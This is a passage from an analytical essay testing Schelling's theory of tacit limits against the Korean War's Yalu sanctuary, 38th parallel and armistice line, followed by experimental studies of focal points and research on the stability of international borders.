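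A worse incident followed on 8 October, when two American jets strafed an airfield in the Soviet Union. Barbour (1950), in *The Chargé in the Soviet Union (Barbour) to the Secretary of State*, suspected that Moscow was collecting such incidents to use later as propaganda. He advised Washington to establish the facts and publish them. On 19 October the United States apologized through the UN and offered to pay for the damage. It also removed the air group's commander and took disciplinary action against the two pilots.

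Washington clearly considered the incident serious, and its response went well beyond what the damage required, but any government that did not want a war with the Soviet Union would have apologized for shooting up one of its airfields, with or without a convention. The Joint Chiefs' later refusal to keep aircraft away from the border is more revealing. By Korean War Online's count, at least three mistaken attacks on Manchuria and Siberia had occurred by the time the State Department asked, that autumn, whether flights along the frontier were necessary. On 1 November the Joint Chiefs answered that ground troops near the border would need air support. They accepted some risk of an accidental crossing to protect those troops.

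Later in the war, American fighter pilots began to cross the Yalu on purpose. The historian Kenneth Werrell found that Sabre pilots often followed MiGs into Manchuria or waited for them near the MiGs' airfields, and that some of their senior officers knew and did not mind. Some pilots recalled switching off the device that identified them to American radar. Pilots were rarely punished. These harmless crossings should show whether the crossing itself mattered, and many commanders in Korea evidently thought it did not matter much.

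The Communist side saw these flights and did not raid the Sabres' bases in response. Both sides therefore kept a narrower limit than the one in the American orders. Fighters could sometimes cross the river, as long as no one bombed Manchuria. Schelling feared that a single deliberate raid on the far bank would lead the Chinese to expect more. Repeated fighter crossings did not have that effect, perhaps because everyone could tell a chase from a bombing campaign.

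### How the Communist side used its aircraft

The Soviet Union limited where its pilots could fly mainly to keep their involvement secret. It had reason to keep them away from the front and the sea, where UN forces might capture them, even if American bombers had been attacking Antung every day. The limits also protected the UN armies from Soviet aircraft, but they are poor evidence that Stalin was offering this protection in exchange for something.

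Chinese commanders were more willing to attack. In early 1951 they planned to move air units to repaired airfields in North Korea and support their ground offensives from there. UN bombers kept destroying the airfields, and the Chinese shelved the plan. Halperin and Schelling took the Chinese reliance on Korean airfields as a sign that China, too, treated Manchuria as a separate class of territory. But China also had a practical reason to rely on them, because some of its aircraft had too little range to attack from Manchuria. Clark's 1953 telegram lists 105 Chinese ground-attack aircraft that could join an offensive only if more forward airfields became usable.

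In November 1951 Chinese bombers did fly a series of raids from Manchuria against Taehwa-do, an island off the North Korean coast that anti-communist guerrillas were using as a base. On the last raid American fighters caught them and shot down several. The raids show that China had no general rule against sending bombers out of its sanctuary, though they do not directly contradict Halperin, since the island was not in South Korea. The losses also gave China a good reason not to try a longer flight to Pusan.

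Schelling's statement that the enemy bombed nothing in South Korea is also wrong for the later part of the war. Small, slow aircraft, many of them Po-2 biplanes, dropped light bombs at night. The Americans called them Bed Check Charlie. In June 1951 one of these raids destroyed a Sabre on the ground at Suwon and damaged several others. In June 1953 another burned about five million gallons of fuel at a dump in Inchon.

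The Americans treated the raids as a nuisance and did not use them as grounds for bombing Manchuria. The limit on the Communist side was therefore one of degree, since the Americans tolerated a few biplanes at night but would not have accepted a large attack. Schelling's argument about "none" and "some" implies that such a limit should be fragile. This one lasted, partly because the Americans were unlikely to mistake a few wooden biplanes for the start of a major offensive.

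The Communist side may have lacked the means for a large air attack on the South in 1951, but that explanation is harder to accept for 1953. Clark counted 830 jet fighters, 250 piston-engined fighters and 220 piston-engined light bombers, and estimated that the enemy also had 100 jet bombers able to reach UN bases in Korea. He thought the most dangerous plan would be to send a few jet bombers in low, at night or at dawn, to trap the Sabres on their airfields, and then follow with at least 50 more bombers and 400 MiGs. He wrote that the enemy had "a broad air capability which he has not yet exploited". Clark was asking for more authority when he gave these numbers, and in 1951 the British had suspected the Americans of exaggerating, but even half as many aircraft could have done great damage.

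There is less evidence of how the Communist leaders saw the American limits. On 18 April 1951 Rusk told the Joint Chiefs about an editorial in the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on MacArthur's dismissal. It argued that the Americans had set out to attack China, found it impossible and removed the general to cover themselves. Rusk was most interested in the implication that the United States was not going to attack China after all. If Soviet leaders believed this, they had noticed the limit, but the editorial credited it to Chinese strength and did not hint that anyone owed the Americans anything in return.

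### Secret Soviet participation and Carson's argument

American intelligence knew that Soviet pilots were flying many of the MiGs. According to Winter-Levy (2019), in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, a review of Austin Carson's book *Secret Wars*, agencies concluded in late 1951 and early 1952 that a "de facto air war" existed between the UN and the Soviet Union. The CIA estimated that up to 30,000 Russians were directly involved. Later estimates for the whole war range from 40,000 to 70,000. The American government kept this quiet. Lineer (1993), in *Evolution of Cold War Rules of Engagement*, observes that the Truman administration accused the Soviet Union of everything except taking part in the fighting.

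Carson argues that Washington kept the Soviet pilots' role secret because public knowledge would have made the war much harder to limit. American politicians and voters who learned that Russians were killing American airmen might have demanded revenge, and Truman could have found it difficult to refuse. By sending pilots and hiding them, Stalin also showed Washington that he was serious but did not want a wider war.

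Carson borrows from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to a theatre. Actors behave one way in front of the audience and another way backstage, and they help one another keep the two apart. In Korea the audience was the public in each country. *Facing Off and Saving Face* calls the result "tacit collusion", in which each government breaks limits out of public view without pressuring the other to respond.

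Combat between American and Soviet forces in Korea is awkward for Schelling's theory, which depends on each side seeing where the other stops. Avoiding such combat was about as conspicuous a limit as the Cold War had. The Soviets violated it and the Americans saw them do it, yet the war remained limited. The outcome seems to have depended on whether a government admitted that it had seen a violation.

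The formula for when a side keeps to a line can take account of this. In the earlier example, each side lost 81 if a limit collapsed, so a crossing that gains 2 is worth making only if the chance of collapse is below about 2.5 percent. A bombing raid on Antung would have been in every newspaper the next day, and the chance of collapse would surely have been higher than 2.5 percent. A few Sabres over Manchuria, or Russians in aircraft with Chinese markings, might have kept the chance below that level as long as neither government drew attention to them.

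Convention has another role in Carson's argument. In *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, Goddard (2020) summarizes the political scientist Dan Reiter's point that an intervention everyone knows about is "covert" only because both sides accept certain signs, such as calling soldiers volunteers, as meaning that it is. Reiter thinks Carson doesn't explain where those signs come from. They look very much like Schelling's conventions, and "not acknowledged" is a simple, all-or-none limit of the kind Schelling thought enemies could find.

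Another contributor to the roundtable, John Schuessler, finds a tension in the theory. If a larger war would be terrible for everyone, it is unclear why hawkish voters would have enough influence to force one. In Korea, hawks may have had that much influence. Millions of Americans had cheered MacArthur when he came home to argue for widening the war, and an announcement that Soviet pilots were shooting down American bombers would have greatly strengthened his case.

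The Americans may also have kept silent to protect a source of intelligence. They learned about the Soviet pilots partly by listening to their radio traffic, and announcing what they knew could have led the Soviets to change their procedures. An American listener quoted in RallyPoint's *Korean War* recalled hearing Soviet ground controllers direct Soviet pilots against American ones. Protecting that source would explain why Washington withheld the details, but it explains less well why Washington did not make the general accusation, which it could have based on what its own pilots had heard in the air.

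### Reciprocity or parallel caution

The Senate's Armed Services and Foreign Relations committees began joint hearings on MacArthur's dismissal on 3 May 1951. The generals who testified said that the enemy's restraint was benefiting the UN forces and that bombing Manchuria would probably end it, but they did not say that the two sides had an understanding.

They had said much the same before they needed to persuade senators. At the meeting on 18 April, Vandenberg said that 800 enemy aircraft could do heavy damage in four or five days, and that defensive measures such as dispersing the UN aircraft and building new airfields would take another four or five months. Bradley counted about nine American anti-aircraft battalions and a few extra batteries in all of Korea, which Vandenberg said was roughly what the enemy had around Antung alone. The testimony was therefore probably sincere. Together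 with the authority that Truman approved that April, it shows that by the spring of 1951 the Americans were sparing Manchuria partly so that the enemy would keep sparing targets on their side.

But the limit at the Yalu is older than this exchange. In August 1950, American orders already forbade pilots to cross the river. The North Korean air force was almost finished and the MiGs had not yet arrived, so the United States had very little to gain from enemy restraint in the air. Bellamy traces the sanctuary to Washington's wish to avoid a war with the Soviet Union in Europe, which is enough to explain the limit in the first months of the war. Reciprocity became another reason to keep it once the MiGs had arrived and the UN forces had something to lose.

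Caution and weakness explain more of the restraint on the Communist side than on the American side, and reciprocity explains less. The Soviet Union limited where its pilots flew to keep their involvement secret. Heavy losses and their aircraft's short range explain most of what the Chinese did in 1951. The best evidence of reciprocity is that in the last year of the war China had bombers that could reach the UN bases and did not send them. The most likely reason is that China feared American bombing of Manchuria, which would mean that it, too, kept its limit on condition that the Americans kept theirs. But the Soviet Union had supplied the jet bombers and may not have wanted them used, or the Chinese may have wanted to save them to defend their own cities. Unlike the American side, China left no known order that made its restraint depend on what the enemy did.

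## The 38th parallel, a conspicuous line that did not hold

Armies crossed the 38th parallel at least four times in the first year of the Korean War. If being conspicuous were enough to make a line hold, the parallel should have been one of the war's strongest limits. It was on every map, it had divided Korea for five years, and nobody could confuse it with another line nearby. No river or ridge ran along it, so any authority it had must have come from what people expected of one another.

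The North Korean army crossed the 38th parallel going south on 25 June 1950. South Korean troops crossed it going north on 1 October, and American troops followed about a week later. The Chinese and North Koreans crossed it going south around the new year, and the UN forces crossed it going north again in the spring of 1951.

The first crossing hardly tests Schelling's theory, which applies only where both sides want a limit. Both Korean governments wanted to be rid of the parallel. Kim Il Sung also had little reason to expect anyone to stop him. In January 1950 Acheson had publicly described an American defence perimeter in Asia that left Korea out. Slantchev, in *Military Threats*, thinks Moscow and Beijing fully expected the North to win quickly.

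The October crossing is a harder case for the theory. The United States and China both wanted to avoid fighting each other, and both knew that a war between them might begin at the parallel.

### The orders of September

On 11 September 1950, four days before the Inchon landing, Truman approved NSC 81/1, a policy that allowed MacArthur to send troops over the parallel to destroy the North Korean army. He could do so only if neither the Soviet Union nor China had sent major forces into North Korea, announced that it would, or threatened to oppose him there. Slantchev concludes that a plain statement from Beijing that week would have kept the UN forces in the South. But the policy was secret, so the Chinese did not know that a statement would be enough.

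After Inchon, unifying the country began to look easy. The Joint Chiefs' orders to MacArthur on 27 September set a further limit. According to the US Army's Center of Military History, they told him that "as a matter of policy" he should use only Korean ground troops in the province next to the Soviet Union and along the Manchurian border. Two days later Marshall cabled that he should "feel unhampered tactically and strategically" in going north of the parallel. Marshall wanted to spare other governments a UN vote on the crossing, because they preferred to find that MacArthur had already crossed when it became militarily necessary.

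American officials were also playing down the line itself. A State Department draft called it "an entirely artificial barrier", and Warren Austin, the American delegate at the UN, said much the same in public. This comes close to Schelling's idea of weakening a limit by getting people used to crossing it. Yet officials at the Pentagon, who also dismissed the parallel as artificial, had admitted in a paper that July that stopping there was the course least likely to provoke Moscow. They expected the other side to notice a crossing even though they thought the line meant nothing as a border.

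### Zhou Enlai's warning

On 3 October Zhou Enlai, China's premier and foreign minister, called in K. M. Panikkar, the Indian ambassador in Beijing. Their conversation reached Washington as a warning that China would send troops to defend North Korea if American forces crossed the parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. Webb (1950) passed the warning on to American embassies two days later in *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*.

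The Chinese record is vaguer. In the Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), Zhou said that if American troops crossed the parallel, China could not sit by and would "take charge" of the matter, but he did not say how. Panikkar pointed out that the Americans might cross within twelve hours, while his own government would need eighteen to act on his telegram. Zhou replied that this was the Americans' affair.

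Zhou's exception for South Korean troops resembled the limit in MacArthur's orders, which also distinguished Korean soldiers from foreign ones. On 5 October the British chiefs of staff similarly proposed that everyone except the South Koreans halt at the parallel for a week or two while the UN called on the North to surrender. A ban on foreign troops beyond some line would have been simple, and either side could have checked it by questioning prisoners. But Zhou wanted the line at the parallel, and the Joint Chiefs had put it near the Yalu, in orders the Chinese had not seen.

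Under NSC 81/1, a Chinese threat to oppose MacArthur in North Korea should have stopped him. Zhou had just made such a threat, but Washington did not take it seriously enough to stop. Acheson told British officials on 4 October that the Chinese were risking nothing, because they had spoken privately to a third party and could deny it later. He compared the dispute to a game of poker in which China had so far staked too little to join. Others distrusted the messenger, whom an official at the British embassy in Washington called volatile and unreliable. The Chinese had also not intervened right after Inchon, when their chances were best, and they lacked air support. Edmund Clubb, the State Department's China specialist, thought it unsafe to treat the warning as a bluff, but the British, the Belgians and the Swiss all doubted that China would start a major war over Korea.

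Slantchev argues that China's signal was unclear because its leaders had not made up their minds, whereas many scholars have blamed the Americans for ignoring a clear one. On 2 October, the day before Zhou saw Panikkar, Mao told the Soviet ambassador that China would not send troops because its Politburo was too divided. Mao did not win the Politburo over to intervention until 5 October. This indecision would also explain why the threat excluded South Korean troops. They had already crossed the parallel, so a threat that covered them would have obliged China to act at once.

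On 7 October the UN General Assembly passed a resolution in favour of a unified Korea. American patrols crossed the parallel that day, and the main force followed on 9 October. The Joint Chiefs told MacArthur that if he met Chinese troops anywhere in Korea, he should keep going as long as he had "a reasonable chance of success". Less than a month earlier, Truman had been prepared to stop if China merely announced that it would send troops.

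Schelling's condition for keeping to a line helps explain the change. In the earlier example, a side loses 81 if the limit collapses, so a side that would gain 20 by crossing should cross if it thinks the chance of collapse is below about 25 percent. After Inchon, the gain from crossing looked larger and easier to get, and collapse looked less likely because China had not intervened that September.

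### MacArthur lifts the bar

MacArthur first planned to stop his non-Korean troops at the waist of the peninsula, on a line from Chongju in the west to the Hamhung area in the east. On 17 October he moved the limit north to a line that came within 40 miles of Manchuria. On 24 October he told his commanders to advance with all their forces, which lifted the restriction on non-Korean troops near the border.

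The Joint Chiefs objected to MacArthur's order by asking for his reasons. He answered that the South Koreans were too weak to take and hold the border areas, that the bar on using other troops there had been only a matter of policy, and that Marshall's message had changed it anyway. He added that the whole subject had come up when he met Truman at Wake Island on 15 October. According to the Center of Military History, nobody else at that meeting recorded any mention of it. The Joint Chiefs let the order stand.

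At Wake Island, Truman had asked MacArthur what chance there was of Chinese interference. "Very little," MacArthur said. He thought the Chinese could get 50,000 to 60,000 men across the Yalu but, without an air force, would face "the greatest slaughter" if they tried to reach Pyongyang. Korean War Online dates the first Chinese crossings to 14 October and Slantchev dates them to 16 October, so the invasion began at about the time he spoke.

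### Why China entered in secret

Mao (1950), in *Telegram Mao Zedong to Zhou Enlai*, reported on 13 October that the leadership had agreed to send troops even without Soviet air support, and that the troops could begin by fighting the South Koreans. They marched at night and hid by day with their animals and equipment, and officers could shoot any man who moved when aircraft appeared. On the eve of MacArthur's November offensive, his headquarters thought there were about 70,000 Chinese troops in North Korea, when there were more than 300,000.

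Schelling found this hard to explain. He thought the UN forces might have been content to stop at about Pyongyang if the Chinese had entered early and openly, while a surprise attack had "no prospect of deterrence". Slantchev argues in *Feigning Weakness* that China faced a dilemma, because the secrecy that would help it fight also made its warning hard to believe.

In his model, two players divide something worth 1. The first player (here China) makes a demand, and the second (the United States) either accepts it or goes to war. Before fighting, the second player can pay to bring up more forces. It does not know whether the first player is strong or weak, and the extra forces are worth their cost only against a strong opponent.

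Suppose a strong China would win with probability 0.7 against an unprepared enemy and 0.4 against a prepared one, while a weak China would win with probability 0.3 or 0.2. Preparing costs the United States 0.2. If the United States thinks China is strong with probability *q*, preparing is worthwhile when

0.3*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) > 0.2,

which means when *q* is above one half. A strong China therefore gains a good deal on the battlefield if the Americans think it is probably weak.

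Now suppose that war costs China 0.1. A surprise attack is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to a strong China, and an attack on a prepared enemy is worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A clear threat might win China 0.7 without a war, but if it fails, the Americans will be ready. If *p* is the chance that the threat works, making it is better than attacking by surprise only when

0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) > 0.6,

or when *p* is above 75 percent. These numbers are invented, and they leave out what China might get from a milder demand. In Slantchev's full model, a strong player sometimes makes a large demand that reveals its strength, and sometimes makes the small demand that a weak player would make. An opponent who hears a half-hearted threat then cannot tell whether the other side is weak or hiding its strength.

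In his book, Slantchev also estimates that an open threat made around the time of Inchon would very probably have stopped the Americans, while one made in early October had at most about a 20 percent chance. These figures are less exact than they look, because most of the difference between them comes from his own judgment that the Americans had come to doubt China's interest in Korea and that stopping had become more damaging for Truman at home. The Communist share of the troops barely changes, from 66 percent in one of his September estimates to 64 percent in his count for October.

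The idea of feigned weakness fits the second half of October better than the first days of the month, when the Chinese were vague because they were undecided. Davies (1950), a State Department planner, suggested another motive in *Memorandum by Mr. John P. Davies of the Policy Planning Staff*. He noted that neither Moscow nor Beijing had reacted at the parallel or at the narrow "neck" of Korea, and thought they had waited until they could plausibly claim to be defending themselves.

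### The waist and the buffer zone

By November the parallel was far behind the front, and some officials were looking for another place to stop. The British proposed a demilitarized zone between the peninsula's narrow waist and the Chinese frontier. The UN forces would hold a line about 150 miles long instead of a frontier of about 400 miles, and China would have no foreign army on its border.

On 17 November, Davies similarly recommended that the UN forces withdraw to the neck and leave the north demilitarized. He wrote that the two sides might establish this through a UN agreement or "tacitly by unexpressed mutual acceptance of the situation". Davies was describing tacit bargaining more than six years before Schelling published his theory of it.

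The Chinese may have had a buffer zone in mind too. On the same day, a source close to the Soviet delegation at the UN told reporters that China would withdraw in return for several concessions, including a zone 40 miles deep, according to Papers Past's *Chinese Communists Announce Terms For Withdrawal From Korea*.

The British tried the idea in Beijing on 22 November, but only unofficially, so no one could rely on it. Holmes (1950), in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Holmes) to the Secretary of State*, reported that their envoy had offered it to a Chinese vice foreign minister as "his personal view". The vice minister asked whether he was speaking officially, and the envoy repeated that he was not.

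On 21 November, Acheson told Marshall and the Joint Chiefs that Washington had already discouraged the British from pressing the plan. The Truman Library's *Situation in Korea* (1950) records that Marshall preferred to make political proposals after MacArthur's offensive, which began three days later, had succeeded. The generals wanted to hold high ground some way back from the Yalu in any case, and Philip Jessup, an ambassador at the meeting, asked whether this was any different from a zone. Acheson said it would be very satisfactory if the Chinese would accept in negotiation what the Americans were going to do anyway.

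| Possible stopping place | Who favoured it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The 38th parallel | Zhou, for American troops | American troops crossed it from 7 October |
| The waist, from Chongju to the Hamhung area | MacArthur at first, for non-Korean troops; later the British | MacArthur sent them past it on 17 October |
| A line about 40 miles from Manchuria at its nearest | MacArthur, for non-Korean troops | He dropped it on 24 October |
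| A buffer zone 40 miles deep | China, according to one press report | No one took it up |
| High ground 10 to 25 miles from the Yalu | Collins | The Chinese attack overtook it |

Neither side had much reason to stop. The Americans expected to be on the Yalu within weeks, and the Chinese had 300,000 men waiting for them in the hills. Schelling would also have expected trouble from so many candidates. There was more than one waist, with another further south between Pyongyang and Wonsan. A zone could have been 40 miles deep or any other depth, and the two sides would have had to agree on who ran it. But ambiguity cannot be the main reason these ideas failed, because the parallel was clear and had failed first.

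### The parallel disappears and comes back

After the Chinese attack succeeded, thirteen countries proposed an armistice, and China had to decide whether to stop at the parallel. Zhou (1950), in *Telegram from Zhou Enlai to Wu Xiuquan and Qiao Guanhua*, told his delegates at the UN on 13 December that the Americans had long since violated the parallel and that it was "no longer in existence". Chinese troops crossed it about two weeks later.

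Zhou was making the same point as Schelling, that breaking a limit may destroy it. This view also suited China while it was winning. By the following July, China had lost two large offensives, and the Communist side was asking to restore the parallel as the dividing line.

Korean War Online's *Point and Counterpoint* describes the argument at the truce talks. Nam Il, the chief North Korean delegate, proposed the parallel as the armistice line, with a strip 20 kilometres wide cleared of troops. He said that all nations had recognized the parallel before the war, and that neither side would lose much because each held some ground beyond it. Joy, for the UN side, replied that armies had already crossed it four times and that an imaginary line had no place in a military armistice. He asked instead for a zone 20 miles wide, well north of the front. He argued that the Communists should compensate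 the UN side with land for giving up its superiority in the air and at sea, which Nam called ridiculous.

On 10 August the two delegations sat in silence for two hours and ten minutes. A smaller group began meeting a week later and got on better. By 22 August the Communist side was willing to discuss a line based on the front if the UN side gave up its claim to compensation. The Communists then suspended the talks over alleged violations of the neutral zone. According to State Department records, American officials believed by early November that the Communists had accepted the battle line in principle. The two sides still disagreed about the town of Kaesong and about whether the line should move with any further fighting.

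The parallel still worried the Americans. In *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Northeast Asian Affairs (Johnson)*, Johnson feared that month that the Communists would return to it. He wrote that the remaining differences between the two sides were too subtle for most people to follow, while the parallel was "simple and readily understandable". He evidently thought that a conspicuous line still had some influence, at least on public opinion.

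The two sides settled on the front rather than the 38th parallel, although the parallel was much more famous. This counts against any version of Schelling's theory in which the best-known line is always chosen. But the front was conspicuous too, as the only line where neither army had to retreat. The UN's proposed zone further north had nothing to single it out, since no one could say how many miles of land an air force was worth. That proposal soon dropped out, though the UN delegates had not really expected to get it. Schelling's theory therefore predicts fairly well which lines would remain under consideration, but it does not explain why the two sides chose the front over the parallel. The explanation has to come from what each side wanted and could hold. The Joint Chiefs thought the parallel useless for defence, and by then the UN forces held ground north of it along much of the front.

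The negotiators arguably just wrote down where the two armies had fought each other to a standstill. This explains the location of the armistice line better than Schelling does, and the standstill was certainly necessary. The armistice line has held for more than seventy years, while the parallel, which was easier to find on a map, lasted only five. Being conspicuous was not enough when one side expected to win beyond the line or did not believe the other would respond. Kim made both judgments in June 1950, and Truman's government made both in October.

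By 1951 those expectations had changed. According to Korean War Online, Acheson held in February that the United States had no obligation to unify Korea by force, and he doubted that the allies would support another attempt. Officials also took China's warnings more seriously. When Zhou issued a new one that month, Penfield (1951) reported from London that most British officials considered it propaganda, but that there was some uneasiness that this time, too, he "may really mean what he says".

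## Whether convention alone can make a line hold

American bombers stopped at the Yalu for the whole war, apart from a few accidents, while neither side stopped at the 38th parallel for long. The two lines differ in too many ways for a comparison to show how much expectations contributed to whether each one held. Since Schelling wrote, economists have tested his idea by paying people to coordinate. Political scientists have compared borders drawn in different ways and studied how governments get around lines that their rivals set.

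### What happens when interests conflict

In 1994 Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden published a stricter version of Schelling's puzzles. They asked one group of about 90 people to name any flower, colour, year or positive number they liked. A second group of about the same size tried to name the same thing as a partner they could not talk to. Geurts (2015) gives some of the results. Blue was the most popular colour among the free choosers, but 59 percent of the matchers wrote red. For the year, 61 percent of the matchers wrote 1990, compared with 7 percent of the free choosers. Two matchers picked at random would have agreed on the year about 39 percent of the time, and two free choosers only a few percent. The matchers evidently set aside their own tastes and looked for the answer that other people would look for.

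These players had no reason to disagree, but the players in Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, did. In the basic version of the game, two players chose X or Y and earned $5 each if their choices matched. X stood out, 76 percent of players chose it, and two random players would have matched 64 percent of the time. The experimenters then changed the prizes so that one player earned more if both chose X and the other earned more if both chose Y. When the larger prize was $5.10 and the smaller one $5, the chance of a match fell to 38 percent, below the 50 percent expected from choosing at random. With a larger prize of $6 or $10, it was 46 or 47 percent. These figures come from a review of the field by Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*.

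Ten cents could disrupt coordination this much if players think only a step or two ahead, as Crawford and colleagues model them. Suppose a player thinks there is a 52 percent chance that the other will hold out for the larger prize. At $5.10, giving way is worth 0.52 × $5 = $2.60 and holding out is worth 0.48 × $5.10, or about $2.45, so the player gives way. At $6, holding out is worth 0.48 × $6 = $2.88, so the player holds out. If both players reason like this, they fail to coordinate in both games. The real choices look similar. At $5.10, the players who stood to gain from X chose it less often than their partners did, and at $6 and $10, most players on both sides chose their own larger prize.

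Schelling had found the opposite in his heads-or-tails game with prizes of $3 and $2. From his figures, two random players would have matched about 58 percent of the time. But he had only 44 players, and a replication supports Crawford's result. Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games*, divided the payoffs by ten in one version and tripled them in another. Larger stakes made people rely more on the conspicuous label when their interests agreed, but made no difference when their interests conflicted. This experiment gives no support to the hope that governments, with so much more to lose than students, would try harder to find the common line. However, its largest prizes were still small.

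In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) designed a game that resembles dividing territory more than choosing between two letters does. Each player had a base on a nine-by-nine grid, and two discs of different value lay between the bases. Without communicating, the players each claimed the discs they wanted. If both claimed the same disc, neither got anything. In one version, each disc lay close to a different base, which suggested that each player should take the nearer one. In the other version, the positions gave no clear hint.

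The table shows how much of the available money two players could expect to take home between them.

| Values of the two discs | Each disc near one base | No clear hint |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84% | 47% |
| 6 and 5 | 65% | 49% |
| 8 and 3 | 51% | 46% |
| 10 and 1 | 37% | 35% |

Nearness should not have mattered to a player who cared only about money, but it helped a great deal when the discs were equal in value and still helped when they were worth 6 and 5. It helped slightly at 8 and 3, and at 10 and 1 the difference was too small to count. Schelling was therefore right that a feature of the map can settle a dispute between people who want different things, though the effect shrinks quickly as the gap between the discs' values grows. Crawford's result seems to come partly from asking people to choose between letters.

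A later experiment tested whether people fail to coordinate because an outcome is unequal or because each is holding out for a different outcome. In what Isoni and colleagues call the pizza night game, a couple who cannot communicate must each pick one of two pizza restaurants. She enjoys pizza more than he does, so she does better wherever they meet, but neither has a reason to prefer one restaurant over the other. Even when one player got 17 and the other 4, players coordinated better in this game than in games where each preferred a different outcome. This suggests that conflicting preferences hinder coordination more than inequality does.

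This may help explain how the Americans could respect a Manchurian sanctuary they resented, since they had no conspicuous line of their own to insist on.

Governments rarely know how much the other side values an outcome. In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) tested whether such ignorance helps, since people who cannot see a conflict of interest have less reason to act on it. Showing players only their own payoffs did not help. They still tried to get the disc that was worth more to them, without knowing whether the other player wanted it too, and they relied on nearness as a cue even less than players who knew both sets of payoffs.

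Two other results support Schelling more. Stefania Sitzia and Jiwei Zheng found in 2019 that teams of two chose the conspicuous option more often than people playing alone, especially when the payoffs differed only a little, and groups usually make the decisions about war. Isoni and Sugden (2025), in *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, again found that players claimed near discs more often than far ones, although some players favoured by the layout declined the advantage.

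Culture also had an effect, as Lebow's criticism would suggest. In 2014 Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing had Americans and Indians play a game with one equal outcome and two unequal ones. When the experimenters made an unequal outcome conspicuous, the Indians were more likely to follow the hint. The Americans responded more when the equal outcome was conspicuous. The results suggest that people from different countries can notice the same hint and still differ in how willing they are to follow it.

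### More than one conspicuous line

Schelling noticed that players converged on a single house on his map but scattered when choosing among several crossroads. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, found that a unique option can fail to bring people together when the alternatives are famous. They offered students in San Diego $5 for choosing the same item as a partner from a list of three. When the list was James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 64 percent of 75 students chose Tianjin, the odd one out. When George Washington and Abraham Lincoln replaced the two obscure presidents, only 22 percent of 89 students chose Tianjin. The rest split almost evenly between the two presidents, and the students matched hardly more often than chance.

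The students could see that Tianjin was different. When the experimenters asked another group to pick the odd one out from the list with Washington and Lincoln, 80 percent chose Tianjin. The famous names drew attention away from the one answer that would have worked. An enemy looking for a limit could make the same mistake if the map contains two well-known lines and one less famous but more distinctive one.

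When there are rival solutions, people can also choose compromises that fail. In a 1992 experiment, Mehta and her colleagues gave two players cards that were worth £10 if they pooled four aces. Each player separately named a share, and both got nothing if their demands came to more than £10. A player who had contributed three of the aces might ask for £7.50, in proportion to the cards, or for half. About half of these players asked for £5 and 12 percent for £7.50, but 24 percent compromised on £6. That demand would fail against a partner who asked for £5, as about half of the partners with one ace did.

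### Old borders and new ones

In all these games, the players had no reason to change their minds once they had matched, but a commander who has found the line may still want to cross it next month. Borders are better evidence of whether a line will hold, because neighbours live with them for decades and sometimes fight over them.

Carter and Goemans (2011), in *The Making of the Territorial Order*, collected data on the new international borders that secession, partition and force produced in the twentieth century. Most of these borders reused older frontiers. States tended to follow administrative lines, such as the one between two provinces of an empire, more than defensible ground or the boundaries between national groups. Borders that reused an old frontier later saw fewer territorial disputes, and those disputes were less likely to turn military. Carter and Goemans (2014), in *The temporal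 dynamics of new international borders*, found that such borders also became stable much faster.

The comparison helps separate the effect of precedent from that of terrain. A provincial boundary may run across open fields, where it doesn't help a defending army. If it still holds better than a newly drawn line, its advantage must come from something other than terrain. Carter and Goemans argue that an old frontier first solves a bargaining problem, because both governments can see it as a place to settle. They argue that it then solves a coordination problem, because everyone nearby already knows where one authority ends and the other begins.

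The second part of that argument gives the old frontier some support beyond convention. Courts, land records, roads and tax offices already stop at a provincial boundary, and moving it would disrupt all of them. People therefore have practical reasons to leave the line alone, even if a clerk first drew it arbitrarily.

The Korean lines fit the pattern. The Yalu had been a border for centuries. The 38th parallel cut through provinces when the Americans chose it in 1945, and it had only five years before the war to become an administrative boundary. But the Yalu is also a large river, so we can't tell from it whether the river or the old border mattered. A large set of borders can help separate the two because it can include old lines without rivers.

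A harder problem is that governments do not choose borders at random. Neighbours who part on good terms can easily keep the old provincial line, while enemies may end up with whatever line their armies hold. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 60 new borders lie between friendly neighbours and 40 between hostile ones. Friendly neighbours reuse an old frontier 80 percent of the time and hostile ones 30 percent. A dispute follows on 10 percent of friendly borders and 50 percent of hostile ones, wherever the line runs. Disputes will then arise on about 11 of the 60 borders along old frontiers (18 percent) and about 15 of the 40 others (38 percent). The old frontiers look twice as peaceful, even though reusing them does nothing to prevent disputes in this example.

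A researcher can reduce this problem by comparing neighbours who were equally hostile when they drew the line, but hostility is hard to measure, and the reasons for choosing a line can be easy to miss. Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet found in *Endogenous Colonial Borders* that Europeans often studied local conditions as they formed African borders, and learned about the frontiers of existing states while negotiating treaties with their rulers. Europeans also used major lakes and rivers as focal points, although Africa's borders have long been the standard example of lines drawn with a ruler. If the paper is right, some African borders that look arbitrary on a map reflected existing political divisions, and those divisions may explain later peace or conflict as well as the line does.

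Old borders can also cause disputes. Abramson and Carter (2016), in *The Historical Origins of Territorial Disputes*, measured how much borders had shifted in different places in earlier centuries and compared this with the territorial claims states made after 1815. Places with many past borders attracted more claims. A government that wants land needs a reason to claim one piece rather than another, and an abandoned border supplies one.

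Abramson and Carter tested whether fighting could explain the new claims, since borders may have shifted most in places that armies always fought over. They estimated how much of the effect of past borders ran through a region's tendency toward military disputes, and found that it did not. The result also held when they left out the past borders of states that still existed after 1815. These checks make a direct effect of precedent more believable, though some other feature of a region could still have produced both old borders and new claims.

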